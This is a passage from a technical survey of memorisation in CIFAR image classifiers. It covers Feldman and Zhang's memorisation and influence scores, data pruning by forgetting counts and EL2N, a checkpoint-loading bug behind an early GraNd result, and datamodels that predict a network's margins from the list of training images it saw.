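Because training thousands of networks takes a lot of computation, Feldman and Zhang tried retraining only the last layer. They trained one ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100 and saved the features it computed for each image just before the last layer. They then trained 4,000 new last layers on these features, each with a random 70% of the images. This was 720 times faster.

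When only the last layer was retrained, just 38 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under the full method. There were still 457 high-influence pairs, but in most of them the two images did not look alike. The new last layers reached 75.8% test accuracy, about the same as the ResNet-50 trained on all the images, although each was trained on only 70% of them.

This is because the features came from a network that had trained on every image. Leaving a bee out when training the last layer does not remove what the earlier layers learned from it. Those layers had placed the memorised bee close to other bees, so a new last layer could label it correctly without training on it. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorisation happens before the last layer. The experiment shows that the earlier layers learn enough for a new last layer to recover a memorised label,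 but the original last layer may still help to memorise it during ordinary training.

### Near-duplicates

Another of Feldman and Zhang's reviewers doubted that the pairs had much to do with a long tail. The reviewer argued that the test set is unlikely to contain a match for a rare training image. The matches might exist only because someone collected several nearly identical pictures and split them at random between the training and test sets. If so, the theory would matter much less for datasets without this flaw.

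The objection about duplicates is partly right. Feldman and Zhang report that pairs with an influence above 0.4 are almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. *Do we train on test data?*, by Barz and Denzler, found that 10% of CIFAR-100 test images have duplicates in the training set, compared with 3.3% for CIFAR-10. But more than 80% of the influences that Feldman and Zhang found are below 0.4. In their reply at NeurIPS, they said that many pairs between 0.15 and 0.3 do not look like duplicates or photographs from the same series, so memorisation would still matter without the duplicates. They based this on looking at the pictures, and did not repeat the accuracy test on a test set without duplicates.

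*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* gives some independent evidence that duplicates explain part of the benefit of memorising on CIFAR-100, though apparently not all of it. Its penalty on memorisation reduced accuracy less on ciFAIR-100 than on CIFAR-100. ciFAIR-100 is a version of CIFAR-100 in which Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicated test images with new ones.

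Duplicates within the training set can hide memorisation, and random subsets only partly prevent this. Suppose $k$ training images show the same rare kind of picture, and a network labels this kind correctly only if it has trained on at least one of them. Networks that trained on image $i$ are always right. The others are wrong only if their subset also left out the remaining $k-1$ images, which has a probability of about $0.3^{k-1}$. The influence of image $i$, both on itself and on a test image of the same kind, equals this probability. It is 1 for a lone image, 0.3 for each of two and 0.09 for each of three. True leave-one-out influence would already be zero with two images, so the random subsets reveal some memorisation that duplicates would otherwise hide. With three or more images, however, the influence of each one falls below both of Feldman and Zhang's thresholds.

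Duplicates with different labels are harder to interpret. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) ranks images by how sharply the loss curves around them. Of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature, 36 belonged to duplicate pairs with conflicting labels. Feldman and Zhang's scores did not identify these images, perhaps because their networks did not train long enough to memorise both labels.

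### Whether the score measures memorisation

The random-label study of 2026 argues that the scores measure generalisation. On CIFAR-100, it found almost no correlation between the scores and its own measure. For that measure, the experimenters give each training image an extra label chosen at random from 10,000 possibilities. A small added layer learns to predict this label from the features that the network computes for its ordinary task, without changing those features. If the layer succeeds, the features must contain enough detail to tell the image apart from others.

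Noise does not explain the low correlation, because the experimenters averaged the measure over 50 runs per image and repeated estimates had a correlation of about 0.9 with each other. The two measures also have different distributions. Feldman and Zhang's scores cluster near 0 and 1, while the random-label results have a single peak.

The two measures can easily disagree about an ordinary photograph of a bee. A network may be able to label it without training on it, which gives a low memorisation score, yet keep enough detail after training on it to give a high random-label result. Feldman and Zhang's score is the right one for testing the long-tail theory, because the theory is about labels that a network cannot work out from other images. Some other measures agree with their score much better. In Kozal and colleagues' experiments, the point in training at which a network learned an image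 for good had a correlation of 0.81 with the subsampled score. Researchers also still use the published CIFAR-100 scores for comparison. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) compares them with a quantity that needs no leave-one-out retraining, and reports a rank correlation of up to 0.76 in absolute value.

The study's penalty experiments are a greater challenge to the idea that memorising helps, because the penalty raised accuracy on ImageNet, although it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100. The use of different networks does not explain these opposite results, since a vision transformer, the type of network used on ImageNet, also lost accuracy on CIFAR-100. On subsets of ImageNet, the penalty helped only if the subset was large. On a version of ImageNet that has very few training images in some classes, networks with the penalty failed completely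 on classes with fewer than 80 training images. For larger classes, the penalty helped only some of the time.

This supports the long-tail explanation where data is scarce, but suggests that memorising may do more harm than good when each class has plenty of images. The ImageNet gain is hard to interpret because the penalty applied only to the last layer of features, and memorisation increased in some earlier layers. When the experimenters applied the penalty to every layer, memorisation fell throughout the network but test accuracy did not improve.

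Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, also reduced memorisation, but by distillation, in which a small network learns from the outputs of a larger one. Distillation raised accuracy and lowered memorisation scores, mostly for images that larger networks memorise more than smaller ones do. Many of these images are ambiguous or mislabelled. The higher accuracy does not contradict Feldman, because the larger network gives the smaller one information that the labels alone would not.

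### What should change on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has fewer classes than CIFAR-100 and more training images in each, and both differences should lower memorisation scores.

Kozal and colleagues tested the two factors separately. To vary the number of classes, they trained networks on the first 10, 20, 50 or 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with the same number of images per class, and scored the images in the first ten classes. The scores rose with the number of classes, most clearly near a score of 1. They suggest that a network of fixed size has to learn more general features when there are more classes, and that these features fit unusual images less well. A simpler reason may also contribute, since a network with 100 classes has more ways to mislabel an unfamiliar image.

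They trained on subsets ranging from 10% to 90% of CIFAR-10. Scores generally rose as the subsets got smaller, except at the smallest size, where the average fell but the most common score rose from about 0 to about 0.1.

Kozal and colleagues also compared two training sets of 25,000 images. The average score was above 0.4 with 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and below 0.2 with half of CIFAR-10. They conclude that the number of classes matters more than the number of images. The comparison alone doesn't establish this, because the CIFAR-10 set had a fifth of the classes but also five times as many images per class. Their scores are also rougher than Feldman and Zhang's, since they come from 250 networks that each trained on half of the available images. But the difference is large and agrees with the average scores expected from the gap between training and held-out accuracy. That gap is about 0.28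 for Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 networks, which reach 72.3% accuracy, and 0.06 for a good CIFAR-10 network.

A repeat of the test on CIFAR-10 should therefore find far fewer memorised images. It should also find fewer high-influence pairs, because a kind of picture that appears once among 500 images of a class would appear about ten times among 5,000. By the calculation for duplicates, each of those ten images would have almost no influence alone. Kinds of picture that appear only once in CIFAR-10 would be about ten times rarer within their class, so fewer test images would match them. CIFAR-10 also has fewer near-duplicates between its training and test sets. Removing the influential images would probably reduce accuracy by much less than the 2.54 points lost on CIFAR-100.

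No one appears to have published this test. Several groups have estimated memorisation on CIFAR-10 without measuring what it does for test accuracy:

- Lukasik and colleagues calculated memorisation scores for networks of many sizes with Feldman and Zhang's method. They used 400 networks per setting, so the limit on the standard deviation is about 0.11.
- Jiang and colleagues published consistency scores for CIFAR-10. These are roughly one minus the memorisation score and contain nothing about the influence of one image on another.
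- Meeus and colleagues estimated the influence of 20,000 CIFAR-10 training images on each other, but not on test images.
- *Label Memorization of CIFAR-10N* (2025) is a data release based on 1,500 networks. It gives the influence of every training image on every test image, but for versions of CIFAR-10 with noisy labels.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) is the closest attempt to test the theory itself, though it is mainly about text and includes CIFAR-10 as an extra dataset. Its memorisation scores come from influence functions on the features of an already trained ResNet-50, so they cannot measure what a network's earlier layers memorise when it trains on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

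Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. With Jordan's 3.29-second recipe, one GPU could train 4,000 CIFAR-10 networks in under four hours.

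## Removing CIFAR-10 training images and measuring the loss in accuracy

Several groups have run experiments on CIFAR-10 that take less compute than Feldman and Zhang's test. They score every training image by how hard it is to learn, remove some images based on their scores, and train new networks on the rest. Researchers call this data pruning. Most of the groups wanted smaller training sets, so they removed the easy images. How much their results reveal about memorisation depends mainly on whether they removed the easy images or the hard ones.

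### The consistency score

Of all the scores for CIFAR-10 images, the consistency score is the closest to a memorisation score. Jiang and colleagues build it from a consistency profile, which shows how often networks label an image correctly without having trained on it, as the training set grows. For image $x_i$ and training sets of $n$ images, the profile is

$$C_n(x_i)=\mathbb E_D\left[P(x_i\mid D)\right],$$

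where $D$ is a random set of $n$ training images that leaves out $x_i$. They trained 2,000 networks at each of nine sizes, from 10% to 90% of CIFAR-10, which makes 18,000 networks. The consistency score is the average of the profile over the nine sizes.

At the largest possible size, 49,999 images, $D$ can only be the full training set without $x_i$. The profile then equals the second term of the memorisation score, whose first term is close to 1 for nearly every image:

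$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=P(x_i\mid S)-C_{49{,}999}(x_i)\approx 1-C_{49{,}999}(x_i).$$

The consistency score also averages over much smaller training sets, where networks make more mistakes, so one minus the consistency score usually overstates memorisation. The overstatement can be estimated because the average of $C_n$ over all images is roughly the held-out accuracy of networks trained on $n$ random images. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty*, trained ResNet-18 on random subsets of CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 83.7% with a tenth of the images, 93.2% with half and 95.3% with all of them. The average of $1 - C_n$ therefore falls from about 0.16 to 0.05 as $n$ grows. Its mean over the nine sizes, interpolating for those they did not test, is about 0.08.

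The same calculation for CIFAR-100 gives 0.55 with a tenth of the images, 0.21 with all of them, and a mean of about 0.32. These numbers are rough because the networks differ from those Jiang and colleagues used, but the gap between the datasets is large. Most CIFAR-10 images have consistency scores near the top of the range. CIFAR-100 is harder overall, but its most regular images are easier to learn from little data than CIFAR-10's.

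Averaging the score over training-set sizes makes it a worse estimate of memorisation but better for ranking images. Networks trained on 90% of CIFAR-10 label most held-out images correctly nearly every time, so thousands of images are almost tied. When networks train on very little data, many images have similarly low scores. Jiang and colleagues found that the ranking from a single size best matched the averaged score when networks trained on 30% of the data for CIFAR-10, 10% for MNIST, and 40% or 50% for CIFAR-100.

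### Scores from ordinary training runs

Ranking images by training 18,000 networks takes a lot of compute, and most pruning work uses scores that researchers can collect during a few normal training runs.

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) count how often a network forgets the label of a training image. Each time an image comes up in a training batch, they check whether the network labels it correctly. A forgetting event occurs when the network was right the last time and is wrong now. An image's forgetting count is its number of forgetting events over the whole run. If the network learns an image and never gets it wrong again, the count is zero and they call the image unforgettable. For ranking, they treat an image that the network never learns as having an infinite count.

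In five runs of ResNet-18 with different seeds, 15,628 CIFAR-10 training images (31.3%) were unforgettable every time. The share was 91.7% for a small network on MNIST. The unforgettable CIFAR-10 images are easy to recognise, such as a plane against a clear sky. The most forgotten images are ambiguous or have unusual features, such as a truck on a brown background.

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, looked for scores that work after only a few epochs. Their gradient score, GraNd, is

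$$\mathrm{GraNd}_t(x,y)=\mathbb E\,\big\|\nabla_w\,\ell(p_t(x),y)\big\|_2 .$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $w$ the network's weights, and $p_t(x)$ the ten class probabilities that the network gives at epoch $t$. The gradient is the direction and size of the weight change that would come from this image alone, and GraNd is its average length over several runs. Each training step adds up the gradients of the images in a batch, so leaving one image out changes how fast the loss falls on any other image by at most a constant times the length of the missing gradient. A low GraNd score therefore limits the image's effect at that step, but a high score doesn't guarantee a large effect, because large gradients can cancel each other out.

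Their simpler error score, EL2N, drops the gradient and keeps only the error in the prediction:

$$\mathrm{EL2N}_t(x,y)=\mathbb E\,\big\|p_t(x)-y\big\|_2 ,$$

where $y$ is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly, the error is 0.11. If it spreads its probability evenly over all ten classes, the error is 0.95, and if it is certain of a wrong class, the error is 1.41. EL2N approximates GraNd when the gradients of the ten class scores are roughly perpendicular and about equally long for every image, which seems to be true after a few epochs.

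Paul and colleagues averaged both scores over ten runs because scores from a single run were noticeably worse for pruning. Ten runs of 20 epochs take as much compute as one full run of 200. EL2N scores at epoch 20 ranked CIFAR-10 images in much the same order as forgetting counts at the end of training.

### Deleting the easy images

Toneva and colleagues removed images in order of forgetting count, starting with the unforgettable ones, and trained ResNet-18 from scratch with five seeds for each training set size. Removing 30% of CIFAR-10 left test accuracy about the same, and removing 35% lowered it by less than 0.2 points. About 31% of the images are unforgettable, so accuracy began to fall at roughly the point where the researchers started removing images that networks sometimes forget. Removing images at random lowered accuracy much sooner.

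Cho and colleagues report results for several scores in the same setting. Their ResNet-18 reached 95.30% on the full training set. The table shows test accuracy in per cent after removing a share of the images, with the spread over repeated runs. The last column is their own method.

| Share removed | At random | Lowest forgetting count | Lowest EL2N | DUAL with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94.39 ± 0.23 | 95.48 ± 0.14 | 95.44 ± 0.06 | 95.51 ± 0.06 |
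| 50% | 93.20 ± 0.12 | 94.94 ± 0.21 | 95.19 ± 0.11 | 95.23 ± 0.08 |
| 70% | 90.47 ± 0.17 | 89.55 ± 0.65 | 91.62 ± 0.14 | 93.04 ± 0.43 |
| 80% | 88.28 ± 0.17 | 75.47 ± 1.27 | 74.70 ± 0.45 | 91.42 ± 0.35 |
| 90% | 83.74 ± 0.21 | 46.64 ± 1.90 | 38.74 ± 0.75 | 87.09 ± 0.36 |

Removing 30% of the images by either score caused no measurable loss in accuracy, while removing them at random lowered it by about 0.9 points. Removing half the images by EL2N score lowered accuracy by about 0.1 points, which is within the spread. Paul and colleagues also found that half of CIFAR-10 could be removed, with a slight gain in accuracy over four retraining runs. They kept the number of training steps fixed, so each image in the half-sized set was used about 400 times instead of 200, and the smaller set saved no computation.

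CIFAR-100 has fewer images per class than CIFAR-10, and fewer of them can be removed without losing accuracy. Cho and colleagues found that removing the 30% of CIFAR-100 images with the lowest forgetting counts lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, while removing 30% at random lowered it by 3.8.

Another experiment by Toneva and colleagues helps to explain why the easy images are dispensable. They trained a network alternately on 5,000 unforgettable CIFAR-10 images and 5,000 images that networks had forgotten at least once. Accuracy on the unforgettable images hardly fell while the network trained on the forgettable ones, but accuracy on the forgettable images dropped sharply while it trained on the unforgettable ones. A network can thus learn most of what it needs to classify a plane against a clear sky from harder pictures of planes, but the easy pictures don't teach it enough to classify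 the harder ones.

This stops working when too few images are left. In the table, removing 80% or 90% of the images by either score does far worse than removing them at random, and a network trained on the 5,000 images with the highest EL2N scores reached only 38.74% accuracy. Paul and colleagues saw the same sharp drop and suggest that the hardest images cover the data badly, so whole groups of ordinary pictures appear in the test set but not in the training set.

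In *Data Pruning*, Freese and Theunissen (2026) removed images in order of their scores and also in the reverse order. They used VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They averaged the scores over ten networks and trained three new networks for each fraction of images removed. They could remove about 40% of the images with little loss in accuracy, and at that point removal by score gave accuracy about 2 points higher than random removal. When they removed nearly all the images, random removal gave the highest accuracy, and keeping only the easiest images worked better than keeping only the hardest.

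Freese and Theunissen argue that an image can be redundant in a large training set and essential in a small one. Its value depends on the other images in the set, so no fixed ranking can be right at every size. This partly agrees with the theory in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher et al., 2022) that it is better to discard easy images when data is plentiful and hard ones when it is scarce. The good result for random removal suggests that a very small training set needs both easy and hard images.

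The method in the last column of the table uses the same idea. The DUAL score multiplies an image's difficulty (one minus the average probability that the network gives the correct class) by how much that probability fluctuates over a window of epochs. Cho and colleagues then sample images instead of taking the top of the list, favouring easier images as the training set shrinks. With 90% of CIFAR-10 removed, accuracy was 3.4 points higher than with random removal. Without the sampling, it was 54.95%, 29 points lower than with random removal.

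### A pruning result that came from a software bug

The original version of *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* contained a more surprising result. Selecting images by GraNd scores from untrained networks seemed to give a much better training subset than random selection, and sometimes one about as good as the full dataset. A network with random weights has no information about which pictures are typical cats, and the paper's reviewers were sceptical.

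Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with an updated copy of the original code and with a separate, much faster program that trains a modified ResNet-18 in 12 epochs. At epoch 20, EL2N worked as reported and GraNd did about equally well. At initialisation, GraNd did no better than random removal, and in the faster program it did worse.

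Kirsch had suspected that GraNd at initialisation mostly reflects the size of an image's pixel values. For a network with a single layer, this follows from a short calculation. The gradient's length is a product of two factors:

$$\big\|\nabla_W\,\ell\big\|_2=\big\|p(x)-y\big\|_2\cdot\|x\|_2 .$$

The first factor is the error that EL2N measures, and the second is the input norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Before training, the network gives each class a probability of roughly 0.1, so the error is about 0.95 for every image and only the input norm varies. After some training, the errors differ a lot between images, and GraNd begins to carry the same information as EL2N.

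The pattern also held in real networks, which have many layers. The rank correlation between GraNd at initialisation and the input norm was very high in two of the three programs that Kirsch tried and strong in the third. Removing images by input norm was no better than removing them at random. The norm depends on things like brightness and contrast, which have little to do with how hard an image is to classify.

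The original result came from a bug in Flax, the software library used to save and reload the networks. When the code asked for the network saved at step 0, Flax treated the zero as a missing step number and loaded the most recently saved network instead. The scores "at initialisation" therefore came from networks that had already trained. This fits another of Kirsch's findings, that GraNd at epoch 20 performed like the original GraNd at initialisation. The Flax developers had fixed the bug in April 2021, but Paul and colleagues did not know about it and had not rerun their experiments. They have since corrected the paper, and their results for EL2N and for GraNd later in training still stand.

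### The hardest images and wrong labels

The images ranked hardest include useful atypical pictures but also mislabelled ones, so a method that keeps the hardest images will keep mislabelled ones too. Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of CIFAR-10's labels at random and found that the most forgotten images were those with wrong labels, and that no mislabelled image was unforgettable.

Paul and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 training images by EL2N score and trained on a window containing 40% of them. Accuracy rose as they moved the window towards harder images, until the window included the very hardest. The best window left out the hardest 500 or so images, or 1% of the training set. After they shuffled 10% of the labels, the best window left out more of the hardest images. When they kept 50% of the data, with the original labels, leaving out the hardest images no longer helped.

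When Freese and Theunissen randomised 30% of the training labels, about 13,500 images, accuracy collapsed as they removed the easy images. The wrongly labelled images had moved to the hard end of the ranking, so training on only the hardest 30% would have meant training largely on errors. When they removed the hardest images first, accuracy initially rose. With EL2N, this order did about as well as a ranking that used the true list of altered labels to remove those images first.

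Random label changes are probably easier to detect than real annotation errors, as Freese and Theunissen acknowledge. A random change can label a clear photograph of a ship "frog", while a human annotator is more likely to confuse a blurry cat with a dog.

### What the removals show about memorisation

An easy image has a memorisation score near zero, which suggests that any one such image can be removed with little loss in accuracy. The pruning curves show that about 15,000 of them can be removed at once with little loss. This is evidence of redundancy in CIFAR-10, but it does not show that the remaining images help because networks memorise them. A difficult picture of a bird may teach the network a feature that it uses on hundreds of other birds, and the long-tail explanation does not cover that kind of benefit.

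To test whether memorisation improves accuracy, researchers have to remove the hard images and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number at random, as Feldman and Zhang did in their removal curve. Without the random control, a drop might only reflect the smaller training set.

The closest experiment of this kind on CIFAR-10 is probably another one by Toneva and colleagues. They removed blocks of 5,000 images with increasing forgetting counts, one block at a time, and trained on the other 45,000. Every training set was the same size, so size cannot explain the differences between blocks. For most of the range, accuracy fell more when the removed images had higher forgetting counts. The drop became smaller again for the most forgotten images, and Toneva and colleagues suspect that some of these are outliers or mislabelled and that training on them lowers accuracy.

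The long-tail explanation predicts these results if many of the most forgotten images have bad labels, but other explanations are possible. Forgettable images in the middle of the range may help because they teach general features. The most forgotten images should include many of the most memorised ones, and removing them reduced accuracy less than removing somewhat easier ones.

Freese and Theunissen included a random control in their experiment with reversed rankings. They report that, on the original labels, deleting hard images first instead of easy ones made little difference under moderate pruning. This suggests that CIFAR-10 networks do not depend heavily on the hardest images. However, the experiment had only three runs at each step and removed 2,250 images at a time, so it could easily have missed an effect of a few tenths of a percentage point. Paul and colleagues warn against discarding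 the hardest images without checking the result on separate validation data, citing Feldman's long-tail theory as a reason.

Another problem is that forgetting counts and EL2N measure how a network does on an image while training on that image, whereas the memorisation score depends on what happens when the image is left out of training. The two kinds of score may still be closely related. Jiang and colleagues found that how quickly networks learn an image correlates very well with its consistency score, and Kozal and colleagues got a similar result with memorisation scores on CIFAR-100. But Paul and colleagues compared GraNd, EL2N and forgetting counts with memorisation scores for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and found no correlation.

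These findings are hard to reconcile, because an image that a network learns late or keeps forgetting usually also has a high error early in training. Two separate groups found the correlation, so it is probably real, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat a pruning curve based on EL2N as a test of memorisation. Ranking by consistency score would be better for CIFAR-10, and Jiang and colleagues have published the score for every training image.

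Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, ran a removal experiment on ImageNet rather than CIFAR-10. They used influence functions, which rely on gradients, to estimate each image's self-influence, meaning how much removing the image from training would change the network's loss on it. They then retrained ResNet-50 without the images with the highest self-influence, and separately without an equal share of those with the lowest. Removing the images with low self-influence hurt accuracy more. They concluded that, in this setting, learning from typical images adds more to accuracy than memorising unusual ones.

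This does not necessarily contradict Feldman and Zhang, who found that removing highly memorised ImageNet images reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. Schioppa and colleagues compared hard images with easy ones and had no random control. Removing either the hardest or the easiest images could reduce accuracy more than random removal, which leaves some of every kind of image. The two methods may also select different images, since influence functions use a trained network to approximate the effect of removing an image, whereas Feldman and Zhang measured it by retraining.

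The ImageNet result also differs from the CIFAR-10 curves, where removing the easiest 30% of images did not reduce accuracy. One likely reason is that ImageNet has many more classes to tell apart and only about 1,300 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. An ordinary photograph therefore has fewer close substitutes in ImageNet, and removing it reduces accuracy more.

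## Datamodels: predicting a classifier's output from its list of training images

Pruning scores rank the CIFAR-10 training images once for the whole test set, so they can't show which training images matter for one particular photograph of a ship. In *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas, Park and colleagues answered that question for every image in CIFAR-10. They trained hundreds of thousands of networks on random parts of the training set and fitted a simple formula, called a datamodel, to the results. It predicts a network's output on one chosen image, the target, from the list of training images that the network saw. The formula contains nothing about the pictures themselves or how training works. Later work has taken up the same goal, which *MAGIC* (2025) calls predictive data attribution.

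### The procedure

Ilyas and colleagues built their datamodels as follows:

1. They drew a random subset containing a fixed share $\alpha$ of the 50,000 training images, for example half.
2. They trained a ResNet-9, a small convolutional network that trains on CIFAR-10 in seconds, on that subset from scratch.
3. They recorded the network's margin on the target, which is its raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong class. The margin is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong.
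4. They repeated this $m$ times and fitted a linear regression that predicts the margin from the list of included images.

Each trained network can be run on all 60,000 images, so one pool of networks is enough to fit 10,000 datamodels for the test images and 50,000 for the training images. When the target is a training image, the regression uses only the networks that did not train on it.

Let $z_i$ be 1 if training image $i$ is in the subset and 0 if it is not. The datamodel for a target is

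$$g(z)=\theta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{50{,}000}\theta_i z_i ,$$

where the weight $\theta_i$ is the change in margin that comes from including image $i$. The regression chooses the weights that minimise

$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(g(z^{(j)})-\text{margin}_j\right)^2+\lambda\sum_i|\theta_i| .$$

The first term is the average squared error over the $m$ networks. The second is the lasso penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that any one prediction depends on a small part of the data. Ilyas and colleagues set the strength $\lambda$ separately for each target, using networks left out of the fit. Without the penalty, a regression on 300,000 networks had a larger error on new subsets than a penalised regression on 10,000 networks with a well-chosen $\lambda$.

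Datamodels predict the margin rather than whether the network was right. More than 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images were either always right or always wrong across the researchers' networks, so a regression on correctness would have no variation to explain for these images, whereas their margins still vary. The researchers also trained 200 networks on one fixed subset and checked whether the outputs for each test image followed a normal distribution, the kind of noise that suits least-squares regression. The margin passed this check, but the loss, the probability of the correct class and the right-or-wrong record failed it for almost every image.

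### A toy case with four training images

Suppose the training set has only four images: a ship seen from overhead, a cat, a dog and an aeroplane. The target is a test photograph of another ship from above, and each network trains on two of the four. With training noise averaged out, the margins are:

| Training images | Margin on the target |
|---|---|
| ship, cat | 4 |
| ship, dog | 4 |
| ship, aeroplane | 2 |
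| cat, dog | −1 |
| cat, aeroplane | −3 |
| dog, aeroplane | −3 |

With a very small penalty, the regression gives

$$g=-1+5\,z_{\text{ship}}+0\,z_{\text{cat}}+0\,z_{\text{dog}}-2\,z_{\text{aeroplane}} ,$$

which matches all six rows. The first five rows are enough to predict the sixth. For a network trained on all four images, the formula predicts a margin of 2. Without the ship the predicted margin is −3, so the network would get the target wrong.

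Besides removing noise, the penalty determines which formula is fitted when several match the data equally well. Every subset here contains exactly two images, so adding 1 to all four weights and subtracting 2 from the constant gives a formula that still matches every row but predicts a margin of 4 for the full set instead of 2. The penalty selects the first formula because its weights have a smaller total absolute value (7 against 9). The same ambiguity exists with 50,000 images and subsets of 25,000. Predictions about removing images from the full training set therefore depend on the assumption that most training images have no effect on a given target.

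### How well the predictions match retraining

Ilyas and colleagues trained a separate pool of networks for each of four subset sizes:

| Share of CIFAR-10 in each subset | Networks trained | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | 71.60% |
| 20% | 750,000 | 81.62% |
| 50% | 300,000 | 89.61% |
| 75% | 600,000 | 91.77% |
| 100%, for comparison | | 93.00% |

Training a network on half of the images took about 17 seconds on one A100 GPU, so a machine with eight of them could train 40,000 networks a day and finish the pool of 300,000 in about a week. For these half-size subsets, the input to the regression was a table of 300,000 rows and 50,000 columns, about 60 gigabytes. Standard software either ran out of memory or did not finish in a reasonable time, so the researchers wrote their own solver, which fits the datamodels for all 10,000 test images at once.

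To test the predictions, the researchers drew new half-size subsets, trained 100 networks on each, and averaged the margins. The Pearson correlation between predicted and averaged margins, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, was above 0.99.

That number pools all the test images, which makes a high value easier to reach. An obvious plane against a clear sky has a large margin whatever the training subset, and an ambiguous cat has a small one, so a formula that returned each image's usual margin would also correlate strongly. Ilyas and colleagues show that the relation also holds within individual images, but the rank correlation between predicted and actual margins for the average test image was much lower, at 0.32 with 100,000 networks. This figure seems to compare the predictions with single networks rather than averages of 100, in which case training noise limits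 how high it can go.

The limit can be written down. With $F(S)$ again standing for the average over seeds and $\varepsilon$ for training noise,

$$\mathbb E\left[(g-F-\varepsilon)^2\right]=\mathbb E\left[(g-F)^2\right]+\mathbb E\left[\varepsilon^2\right].$$

Even a perfect datamodel, with $g=F$, has an error of $\mathbb E[\varepsilon^2]$ when it predicts the outputs of single networks. Ilyas and colleagues estimated this minimum error and plotted the datamodels' error against it as the number of networks grew. They do not state the size of the remaining gap between the two, but they found that the datamodels' error levels off only with many more networks than influence studies usually train.

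A datamodel predicts $F(S)$, so it describes a training procedure rather than a single network. If only some runs classify a photograph correctly, the datamodel can predict the average margin but cannot explain why one network got it right and another got it wrong.

### Removing chosen images

Datamodels are fitted to random subsets of the training set, so predicting outputs for random subsets is relatively easy. A more useful test is to remove particular images from the full training set. A linear datamodel predicts that removing a set $R$ will lower the margin by the sum of the weights of the images in $R$, $\sum_{i\in R}\theta_i$.

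Ilyas and colleagues tried this on 300 test images, 30 from each class, with datamodels fitted to half-size subsets. For each target they removed between 10 and 1,280 training images (0.02% to 2.6% of the data) and retrained, usually 20 times per removal to average out the noise. They chose the images in five ways:

- the largest positive weights in the datamodel
- the most negative weights
- the highest scores from influence functions
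- the highest scores from TracIn, another gradient-based method
- the training images closest to the target in a trained network's features

Predicted and actual changes in margin had a rank (Spearman) correlation of 0.98 and a Pearson correlation of 0.96. Pooling removals of such different sizes raises these numbers, as pooling images did above, but the correlation was even higher within each of the five ways of choosing which images to remove. Plots for five individual targets also show the margin falling steadily as more images are removed, roughly as predicted.

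They also looked for cases where the method fails. Removing up to 10,240 images, a fifth of the training set, scattered the results more widely around the predictions, though the correlation stayed high. Removing up to 2,560 images with zero weight had a negligible effect on the target. This is a good check on the penalty, because if it had wrongly set thousands of small weights to zero, removing those images together should have changed the margin.

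Ilyas and colleagues also used the weights to find groups of test images that depend on the same training data. They treated each test image's 50,000 weights as its coordinates and looked for the directions along which the images vary most. Images at one end of a direction tended to share a visible feature, such as pose or colour. When they removed the training images with the largest coordinates in one direction and retrained, the margins of test images at that end fell and the margins of test images at the opposite end rose. The average margin over the whole test set hardly changed.

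### Data support

The data support of a test image is the smallest set of training images whose removal makes networks misclassify it on average, meaning that the mean margin over runs is below zero. This is close to, but not the same as, misclassifying the image in more than half the runs. In the toy case, the data support contains only the overhead ship.

Finding the exact support would mean retraining on every possible subset. Ilyas and colleagues used the datamodel to narrow the search:

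1. They sorted the training images by their weight for the target.
2. They removed the top 10, then the top 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280, and trained 20 networks on what remained each time.
3. They fitted a steadily falling curve to the average margins and found where it crossed zero.
4. They added 20% to that number as a safety allowance.

For 300 targets, this takes 48,000 trained networks. The 20% allowance is needed because removing exactly the estimated number of images flipped only 67% of the targets, while removing 20% more flipped 92%. The estimates are upper limits, since removing a smaller set of images that the datamodel does not rank highest might also flip the target.

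For about half of the sampled test images, removing a small set of training images chosen with datamodels flipped the classifier's prediction. Ilyas and colleagues put the size of this set at fewer than 200 images (0.4% of the 50,000 training images) in their introduction, and at 250 or fewer (0.5%) where they describe the experiment. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 training images was enough. The best of the other ranking methods needed to remove more than 600 to flip the same share.

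Some of these predictions were probably fragile to begin with. A ResNet-9 trained on all of CIFAR-10 gets 7% of the test images wrong, and many others have margins only a little above zero, so a small change in margin is enough to flip the prediction. Still, a median of about 200 images is small when each class has 5,000 training images.

This is consistent with the pruning experiments, in which removing 15,000 images caused no measurable loss of accuracy. Pruning removes images that the rest of the data can replace, whereas the search for a data support considers only one target and removes the replacements as well.

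Data support differs from leave-one-out influence in the same way. Thirty similar training photographs can together decide a prediction even if each has a leave-one-out influence near zero. Data support seems more informative on CIFAR-10, where an unusual kind of picture is likely to have several examples. Ilyas and colleagues suggest using support size to measure how far a network has memorised its answer to a test image. This makes sense for a support of one or two images, but less so for a support of 200.

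Mislabelling training images flips a prediction more effectively than removing them, because a mislabelled image also trains the network towards the wrong class. For each target, Ilyas and colleagues found the wrong class with the highest average score and gave that label to the training images with the largest datamodel weights. Mislabelling 35 images per target was enough to flip the predictions for half of the targets.

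### Joint regression and differences of averages

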